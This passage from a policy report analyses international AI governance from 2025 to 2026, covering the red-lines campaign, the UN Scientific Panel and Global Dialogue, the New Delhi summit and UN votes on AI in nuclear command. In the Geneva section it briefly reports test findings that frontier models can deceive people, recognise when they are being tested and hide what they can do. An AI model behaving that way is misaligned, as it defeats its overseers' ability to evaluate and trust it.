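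The statement's request is clearer than the letter's, but its limit is weaker, because a restriction that ends once self-improvement is safe is not a red line. It may be more realistic for that reason, since governments could accept a temporary limit without deciding that nobody may ever build such systems. The statement also had less distinguished support, at least at first. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had backed it, none of them a former national leader.

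### The deadline in December 2026

In early December 2026, less than a month before the Global Call's deadline, there was no international agreement on AI red lines. No government has signed the Call, and none appears to have endorsed it in any other way. Some governments sent officials to the workshops, and many supported other statements on AI that autumn, but neither amounts to accepting the Call's demand for enforceable prohibitions by a fixed date.

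The organisers' September statement makes it fairly clear that the deadline would pass unmet. They noted that their letter had asked for red lines by the end of 2026, then called on governments to open negotiations "now" on thresholds and on an authority to verify them, which would have been unnecessary if talks had been under way. They welcomed the Call for Control, which a group of national leaders had signed that week, and urged more governments to join it, but evidently did not think it had started the negotiations. The campaign had hoped for a list of red lines at the Global Dialogue in July, but the UN Secretary-General was still describing there what "any future agreement" should contain, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

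Governments were paying more attention to AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The campaign may have contributed, but the July incident and the rapid progress of the models would probably have had a similar effect without it.

The fifteen-month deadline was ambitious but not absurd. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited other governments to sign a landmine ban by the end of the following year, and they did so fourteen months later. But campaigners had already been working on the issue for several years, negotiators knew which weapon they were banning, and Canada was willing to lead. The red-lines campaign began its fifteen months without an agreed list of prohibitions, and it has yet to find a government to lead as Canada did.

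## The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue: wide support and American opposition

On 26 August 2025, shortly before the red-lines campaign's letter, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaigners had hoped to see red lines defined at the Dialogue. Most governments welcomed both bodies. The United States let the resolution pass, but six months later it voted against appointing the Panel's members and said that both bodies exceeded the UN's mandate.

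### What the resolution set up and what it left out

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) first establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may therefore report that safeguards against some danger are failing, but it may not tell governments to ban the technology responsible. It also has no power to demand unpublished test results from companies, so its knowledge of frontier models depends largely on what developers and testing institutes choose to release.

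The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, which is important because the companies under study employ many of the experts.

Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet at the second body, the Global Dialogue, for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. They discuss cooperation and share experience on seven topics. The first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the others include human rights, open-source models, and developing countries' lack of computing power and skills. Two co-chairs then write a summary on their own authority, so no government has to accept any of it.

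Under a more ambitious paragraph of the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in May 2027, are to hold consultations in which governments agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The review falls in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the two bodies should continue.

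Neither body can make rules or deal with military AI. At the adoption, Russia insisted on a strict reading of the military exclusion, saying that other forums already covered the most relevant military questions. But some of the gravest risks are hard to classify as civilian or military. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an army's, and the Panel is allowed to study only the civilian risks.

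The bodies are also cheap, and governments gave up very little by supporting the resolution. Just before the adoption, a UN official estimated some of the new costs at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. The estimate excluded travel, which donors were expected to fund, and meetings whose format was still undecided.

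### Why nobody called for a vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and supporters presented this as a sign of unity. The Danish delegate, speaking for the European Union, said it sent "a strong signal to the world". But immediately afterwards, several delegates stressed the limits of what they had agreed to.

Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text, a step that lets a state distance itself from a resolution without blocking it. The American delegate said the United States regarded the Panel as a non-binding scientific process and saw no need for governments to agree on common understandings. The United States also rejected attempts by global bodies to assert "undue influence" over AI governance, and dissociated itself from the references to gender and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It had reportedly raised similar objections to the Paris statement.

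Other states thought the resolution too weak. Iran complained that the negotiators had largely disregarded the priorities of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The group had wanted regular meetings between the Panel and all member states, a central role for governments in nominating its members, and a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years. The EU, which had fought for the Panel's independence from governments, said the process had been "tougher than expected" and that it was not entirely satisfied either.

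The United States could easily have forced a vote. Later the same morning it forced one on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were evidently willing to cast the only vote against a text, so their restraint on AI was deliberate. It suggests that in August 2025 Washington thought it could tolerate two bodies with no authority over it, a more relaxed position than the one it took a month later.

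### The Security Council debate and the launch of the Dialogue

AI came up on four days in a row when world leaders gathered in New York that September. The campaigners launched the Global Call on the 22nd, President Trump spoke to the General Assembly on the 23rd, the Security Council debated AI on the 24th, and the Global Dialogue opened with a ceremonial session on the 25th.

The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to the Council. He said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", grouping it with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios wanted other countries to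 build their own AI systems on secure American infrastructure, which would make American technology the global benchmark without a treaty.

CSIS found that the United States was the only country to push back, and that this was a sharper break than its refusal to sign in Paris, where American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance. Kratsios's remark about existential risk was also new, because he openly objected in the Security Council to discussing catastrophic harm. After Paris, the only evidence that the administration held this objection had been a second-hand newspaper report.

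China took nearly the opposite line. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for norms and standards based on international consensus, and China warned that AI governance must not become a game for rich countries. Ma also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly meaning American export controls on advanced chips. In August, Russia had likewise attacked "illegitimate unilateral measures" that hold back technological development, and it wanted the UN to play the key role in governing AI.

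The United States, China and Russia each objected to limits that other countries might impose on them, and none offered in their statements to restrict their own developers. China's support for the UN is therefore better evidence that it wants a say in the rules than that it would accept strict ones. CSIS thinks China saw UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence while the United States withdrew.

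Most other governments wanted cooperation of some kind. South Korea, which presided over the Council that month, had worked with the Netherlands to draft a 2024 General Assembly resolution on the responsible use of military AI. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* quotes David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, as saying that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics. He called for resilience, by which he meant that societies should learn to use the tools and embed them safely. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for meaningful steps to narrow the gaps in infrastructure, capacity and skills. President Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa of Portugal came closest to a red line when he said that human control over weapons "cannot and should not be delegated". The new Panel and Dialogue could not address human control over weapons because they exclude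 military AI.

The day before the debate, Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which makes it harder to call the American position a blanket refusal. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him as hoping that the UN could "play a constructive role", and as saying that AI could be dangerous as well as one of the great things ever. Checking laboratories for signs of a weapons programme would be a serious international intrusion. The United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the same treaty in 2001, so Trump's proposal, if he meant it, was a change of direction.

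The plan would not have restrained AI developers unless states also agreed that the convention covers models that help people make pathogens. But it shows that the administration would consider international verification, with the UN involved, if it shared the aim and could supply the technology. A State Department spokesperson told NBC News that Washington favoured "international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. That position leaves room for agreements among allies, and possibly for narrow ones with rivals, but almost none for a UN body with general authority over AI.

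The United States stayed away from the launch on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta both took part. Secretary-General António Guterres said that every country would now have a seat at the table. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, warned that AI's benefits were concentrated in a few places, that governance was too slow and that AI used a lot of energy. She did not mention loss of human control or weapons of mass destruction (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Spain promised €3 million, one of the few commitments that day to include a figure.

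### How the Assembly appointed the Panel

The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the 40 places. Guterres chose the members after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies, according to Inquirer. His list, published on 4 February 2026, included two people from the United States, the maximum for any country (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* gives the nationalities).

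This time the United States demanded a recorded vote. On 12 February the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the UN had not chosen the members transparently.

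Most of this is a poor description of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything and to which no state has ceded any authority. It makes more sense as an objection to what might follow, since a respected scientific body could create pressure for rules that Washington does not want. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The Assembly voted on the list of members as a whole, and Ukraine also had doubts about who was on it. It abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Even Britain, which supported the Panel, asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

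The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The 117 supporters were twice the number of states that endorsed the Paris statement and about 61 per cent of the UN's membership, although 72 members did not vote. That share is well above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third, but the norm these states supported is that the UN should assess the evidence on AI. A government can support that and still oppose every limit on AI, or care mainly about something else. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Uruguay, now speaking for the Group of 77, emphasised access to public services, education and health care.

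### Geneva, July 2026

The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Six months earlier, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned that the event must not become two days of scripted national statements. The four themes were AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gaps between rich and poor countries, safe and compatible systems, and human rights. Severe risks from frontier models came mainly under the third theme, which also covered how to make different countries' rules compatible.

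The Panel presented a preliminary report on the first morning. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, who had also led the international safety report published before the Paris summit, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio told delegates that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions or laws, and no sign that progress was slowing. According to the session transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, tests had shown that frontier models could deceive people, recognise when they were being tested and hide what they could do, which makes them harder to evaluate reliably.

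Ressa illustrated some of the findings with specific cases. A frontier model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video software FFmpeg. This ability lets defenders find and repair such flaws, but it also lets attackers find and exploit them. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". In the third case, a 14-year-old boy died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that never suggested he seek help.

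All 40 members had to agree on the report, so it included only claims that survived objections from the most sceptical members. For this reason, Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Governments therefore have good reason to take its contents seriously, but it probably understates risks on which experts are still divided, such as loss of control.

The report makes no policy recommendations, as the resolution requires. Bengio left those to the delegates, but said that in his own opinion the current path was "seriously dangerous" and member states needed to wake up. He had signed the Global Call and Ressa had announced it. A government that already distrusted the Panel could use this to question its neutrality, though two people would struggle to control a text that needs the consent of 38 others.

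### Red lines at the Dialogue

In his opening speech, Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. His examples concerned human rights. He said AI must never strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and humans must make the high-stakes decisions in courts, health care and policing. The rule about human decisions is specific enough for an inspector to identify a violation, but dignity and discrimination would need much more definition first.

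Guterres discussed frontier models under safety, and his proposals for them were milder. He wanted common baselines for these systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, which resemble the shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul and then abandoned. He was most precise about children, for whom he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would pledge not to release any system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight, and not to let their AI generate sexual images of children. Their systems would also have to stop and connect a child in distress to a human. The ban on sexual images is a true red line, but the pledge would bind only the companies that chose to make it.

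Several leaders, including the president of Ireland, went further, according to Richardson, a participant from the G20 Interfaith Forum. They warned that the top AI companies were moving towards recursive self-improvement, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds (*The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) called for clear bans on systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Civil society groups asked that the co-chairs' summary include red lines on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

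The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment.
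- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these is a limit. The third comes closest, but a company can "consider" the protection of children and still release the same product. The pledge that Guterres had proposed the day before would have stopped that release. Agreement was strongest on the needs that most delegations shared. Most came from countries without an AI industry, which had far more to gain from investment in computing power than from a threshold for models they will never build.

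The United States attended, although it had called the Dialogue an overreach in February and had stayed away from the launch. According to Richardson, its representative described AI as a transformative new industry and said that governments should treat companies as full partners because companies often understand the technology better. The speech was consistent with Vance's in Paris and did not suggest that the United States had changed its mind about rules.

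### Whether evidence has to come before limits

Sceptics can point to what the two bodies lack. CSIS judged at the launch that the Dialogue mattered less for its regulatory effect than as a "symbolic signal of political will", and that American opposition had greatly reduced its relevance in the near term because the United States leads in the technology. CSIS also described the founding resolution as a "minimum common denominator". Nothing in Geneva contradicted these judgements. By the five tests for a summit text, the Dialogue has so far produced no specific limit, nothing binding and nothing to check, and taking part requires little of a government beyond attending.

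The case for patience is that governments cannot agree on limits for AI until they agree on the facts. Ressa told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms. Until now those countries have had to rely on what AI companies and a few rich governments tell them, and the Panel gives them another source. They could use what they learn without waiting for a treaty, for instance by refusing to buy a system that fails an independent test.

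The argument is much weaker for the United States and China, whose decisions matter most. Both have institutes that study frontier risks, and the first International AI Safety Report was public before the Paris summit, where governments ignored it. A second scientific report will not by itself persuade a government that has read the first and has other reasons to hold back. Evidence could in principle settle the factual disagreement in Kratsios's remark about existential risk, but an administration that rejects the Panel's standing is more likely to listen to its own testers.

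The history of environmental agreements gives some support to both sides. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a framework convention on climate two years later. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, even as the evidence grew. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had fully established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Workable substitutes were in prospect, and the main American producer had come to support regulation. Evidence helped in both cases, but the interests of the leading producers had more influence on how strict the limits were and who accepted them.

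Another difficulty is that the Panel reports once a year on research that others have already finished, while Bengio told delegates that by some measures AI capabilities were doubling every few months. If governments wait for each year's consensus before negotiating, they will be discussing models that companies have already replaced. Ressa seemed to recognise this when she asked them not to wait for certainty "that will not arrive in time to matter".

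The Panel could still make limits easier to agree on if it described dangerous capabilities in terms that negotiators can copy into a text, which a non-prescriptive report can do. The first chance to use such work is the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, when the co-chairs must try to turn two years of discussion into common understandings among governments. The American delegate called this step unnecessary on the day the Assembly created the Dialogue.

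## The New Delhi AI Impact Summit of February 2026

The fourth AI summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, four days after the United States voted against the appointment of the UN's Scientific Panel. It ran until 20 February and produced a declaration that the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed, the first text in the series to have the support of all four.

### Access before safety

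India wanted the summit to deal with how people use AI, and especially with countries that risk missing out on it. The programme had three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, or "chakras", on subjects such as skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing power. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes this as a shift from developing frontier models safely to spreading the benefits of AI. For most governments, sharing in those benefits is the more immediate problem. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

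The working groups mostly produced shared resources. One such resource, the Global AI Impact Commons, describes AI projects that have already worked somewhere, in a standard format that helps officials elsewhere decide whether to copy them. The entry on Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use and African users are now piloting, covers the money, staff and partners the system needs. Singh and colleagues, whose think tank advised the working group behind the Commons, suggest adding projects that failed, which would make the Commons much more useful to a ministry deciding what to buy.

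The summit was also an enormous trade fair. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000 and calls the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. This looks optimistic, because the two largest pledges are $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035.

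### What the declaration contains

The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm", "governance" or "human rights". It comes closest to these subjects in two short paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories note there that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important, but they do not name any. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

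Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. Such counts are crude, since the Paris statement refers to safety six times without naming any severe risk. But the change of vocabulary in New Delhi looks deliberate. India's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an "AI Safety Commons" where countries could share tests and tools. The declaration replaces "Safe" with "Secure" and calls what is apparently the same project the "Trusted AI Commons".

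The declaration places almost no obligations on its signatories, and it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would breach it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages, and six times the signatories merely "take note" of something, such as a charter on access to AI resources that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed separately.

### Who endorsed it

The number of endorsers rose for several days after the summit. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

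The official lists of endorsers differ slightly. The copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) from the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A fuller list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has three more names by the entry for Liechtenstein, which suggests 92 endorsers, 90 of them states. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, so they probably counted the organisations twice.

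The ninety signatory states make up about 47 per cent of the UN's membership, compared with 30 per cent for the Paris statement. The embassy's list includes China, all 27 EU countries and every G7 member, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Israel and Iran. The number of African signatories rose from seven in Paris to at least twelve, although South Africa and Nigeria, which signed in Paris, are missing.

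### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi, after refusing to sign in Paris a year earlier. Differences between the two texts on the disputed subjects help to explain the change.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The UN | General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, a planned panel and dialogue | Not named; only "existing international and other initiatives" |
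| Inclusion and gender | "Inclusive" in the title; gender equality | Neither term; "Welfare for all" |
| Environment | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" | AI's demands on energy and natural resources; energy-efficient systems |
| Risks to information | Named | Not mentioned |
| Severe risks from frontier models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Indian text avoids nearly everything that the US government had reportedly disliked in Paris. It treats the environment mainly as a matter of efficiency, which also saves companies money. The signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty", a phrase that suits both China and a US administration hostile to international bodies.

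These changes predate the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. Governments may have bargained over earlier drafts, but nothing said on stage in New Delhi noticeably changed the text.

The wording does less to explain why Britain signed. In Paris it had complained of too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, said in March 2025 that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part, according to Parallel Parliament. The New Delhi declaration has plenty about opportunity and uses the word "security", but it does not mention national security or discuss global governance.

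Britain signed the New Delhi statement even though it was weaker than the Paris one. That makes it less convincing that Britain refused the Paris statement for being too weak, and more likely that it had not wanted to side against Washington. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, did speak of "baking in robust and fair safety standards", Eastern Eye reported. But the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) gave its priorities for the summit as growth, jobs and public services.

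### Kratsios rejects global governance and Washington signs

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation. He had attacked global governance of AI at the Security Council in September, and he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the summits' progress from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the new names were largely cosmetic. He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", and argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

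Many listeners would have concluded that the United States would again refuse to endorse the declaration. Just before it came out, the American news site Common Dreams (2026) reported that Washington would apparently not endorse it.

Signing the declaration was consistent with the speech's rejection of governance, because the declaration makes every measure voluntary and so sets up no governance. The signature is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's advice in the same speech that governments should not join "purely symbolic" international efforts, since the declaration comes close to being one.

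Kratsios also promoted American AI. He told governments that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best available technology, which he said was American, instead of trying to build everything themselves. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the help offered, including a new fund at the World Bank, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, and a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. A summit about access suited this sales pitch well, because governments that want affordable AI are potential customers.

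India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. Nolan reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned against depending on foreign suppliers and argued that every government and hospital needs control of its own "turn-on and turn-off button" for AI.

Brookings sees the American endorsement as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. This is plausible, and Kratsios did say that regulation is necessary to earn the public's trust, provided it is national and specific to each use of AI. But the Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds was also voluntary and non-binding, and Kratsios's remarks about speculative risks make it doubtful that Washington would have signed that plan.

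### Company pledges and the second safety report

Thirteen AI developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in languages and cultures that current tests neglect. Better testing could prevent harm such as the medical mistranslation into Tigrinya that the UN's Panel later reported. But the companies kept "flexibility" over how they test, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, and neither promise would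 stop them from releasing a model that does badly on the tests. The pledges neither cancelled nor added to the promise that companies had made in Seoul to stop in extreme cases.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

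The summit declaration does not mention the second International AI Safety Report, which Britain released before the summit and Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report covers AI agents as well as chatbots, and discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model turns out to have a specific ability. It also states plainly that the tests are immature. The report gave governments more practical advice on designing limits than they had a year earlier.

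### Whether agreement had returned

An optimist can point out that the summits had nearly lost the United States in Paris and now had it back. China and the United States had endorsed the same text on AI during a bitter contest over chips, and Russia had joined for the first time. A forum that includes all three may be useful later if an accident or a new capability makes governments want limits urgently, because building one during a crisis would be much harder.

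But the signatures are weak evidence that the governments had come to agree on anything. The United States had not dropped its objections to global governance, and India had written a text that avoided the subject.

The dropping of limits only partly explains why agreement returned. Governments had already dropped them in Paris, where the United States and Britain still refused to sign. Between Paris and New Delhi, the text mostly lost the language of the UN, inclusion and gender, along with the last mention of any risk. So the absence of limits was not enough to win American support. It may well have been necessary, but nobody tested this, because India did not propose a limit that the United States could accept or refuse.

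China's signature raises the same suspicion, because China had endorsed two earlier summit texts that also lacked limits and had not signed the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds.

### Who should attend, and what summits should decide

In a paper written before the Paris summit and circulated again in January 2026, Velasco and colleagues proposed a way to keep frontier risks on the agenda while more countries joined. They set out three possible scopes for the summits: the governance of advanced AI alone, advanced AI with its opportunities included, or advanced AI plus broader subjects such as work and culture. They also compared four ways to decide who attends: the host's choice, fixed membership criteria, a core group with guests, or an open invitation to all countries. An open summit has more legitimacy, but a large and varied group finds it harder to agree on anything concrete.

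They recommend splitting the summit into two tracks. In the first, governments chosen for their AI industries, expertise or regulation would negotiate on advanced AI, with leading companies possibly attending as observers. In the second, a much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Hosts would control only the second track's agenda. The first track would follow a multi-year plan agreed by its members, and any political declaration should concentrate on that track. Members would choose hosts two years in advance, and past, present and future hosts would work together.

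Under this design, New Delhi had a large second track but no first track. The governments needed for a first track were present. Velasco and colleagues suggest sixteen members for it, including the United States, China, India, the EU and the United Arab Emirates, and all sixteen endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But at least one of them did not want to negotiate about frontier risks, and a separate track would not have changed its mind.

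The proposal also has a legitimacy problem, because the suggested core group contains no African or Latin American country. Singh and colleagues value the Indian summit because it showed that the main developers of frontier models need not define the discussion. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, since a country without an AI industry can still be harmed by a dangerous model and so has an interest in who checks it. In the same collection, Bharadwaj suggests an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to do so. Bharadwaj sees little support for a global watchdog with inspection powers.

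Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a month after the UN's second Global Dialogue, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In August 2026 the Swiss government chose two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", which puts a form of "safety", the word missing from the Indian declaration, back on the agenda (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to lead the work, and said that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda or the political outcome. When it first offered to host, in 2025, it also wanted to highlight international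 law and fundamental rights. "Safe use" could still mean no more than it did in Paris, and the Swiss plans do not yet include any proposal for a threshold or a prohibition.

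## UN votes on AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons

India won the support of ninety states for the New Delhi declaration by leaving disputed subjects out of it. At the UN General Assembly, a government can put a resolution on a disputed subject to a recorded vote, and the UN publishes which states voted for it, voted against it or abstained. Since 2023, governments have held such votes on AI in the command of nuclear weapons and on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes both among its examples.

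Recorded votes tend to reveal more than summit signatures. All states vote on the same text on the same day, whereas a summit host can quietly drop a sentence to get an objector to sign. Delegates often explain unpopular votes, and sponsors reintroduce many texts every year, so it is easy to see when a government changes sides. But voting for a non-binding resolution is as easy as signing a declaration, and it is easiest for a state that the limit would never affect. A country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing when it votes that humans should control them, so the votes of the nine nuclear-armed states are the most informative on that subject.

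### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The campaign for red lines cites this as a precedent. The understanding has the form of a red line because it allows no circumstances in which an AI system may take the decision, but it has no legal force, does not define human control, and gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance.

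The Biden–Xi wording also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in August 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. An AI system could analyse satellite data, report incoming missiles and recommend a response, which a president with a few minutes to decide then approves. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording because a human took the decision. Whether it would satisfy the 2022 wording depends on how much the officers who passed on the warning could question it.

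That example is close to what specialists fear. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that developers have little data to train or test such a system on, because nuclear command systems operate in highly sensitive environments. The AI may do well in simulations and then raise a false alarm in actual operations. An adversary could also corrupt its training data to make it ignore certain threats. Operators under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

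Both presidents gave up little in the understanding, since neither country was known to want a machine to start a nuclear war. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate more. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles after an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts officers in a bunker would take the last step. A public promise not to automate further might carry some weight with such a government's generals.

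The American promise has also survived a change of government. In May 2026 the Trump administration, which had reversed much of Biden's policy on AI, told the other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records this and similar statements by six other nuclear-armed states. In American military usage, a human is "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise a weapon's targets, and "on the loop" if they can only step in to stop the weapon.

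### The resolution on nuclear command

Mexico brought the principle to the General Assembly in the autumn of 2025. The Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), makes four main points:

- It demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
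- It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons, and to inform other governments voluntarily about how they carry those policies out.
- It asks for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

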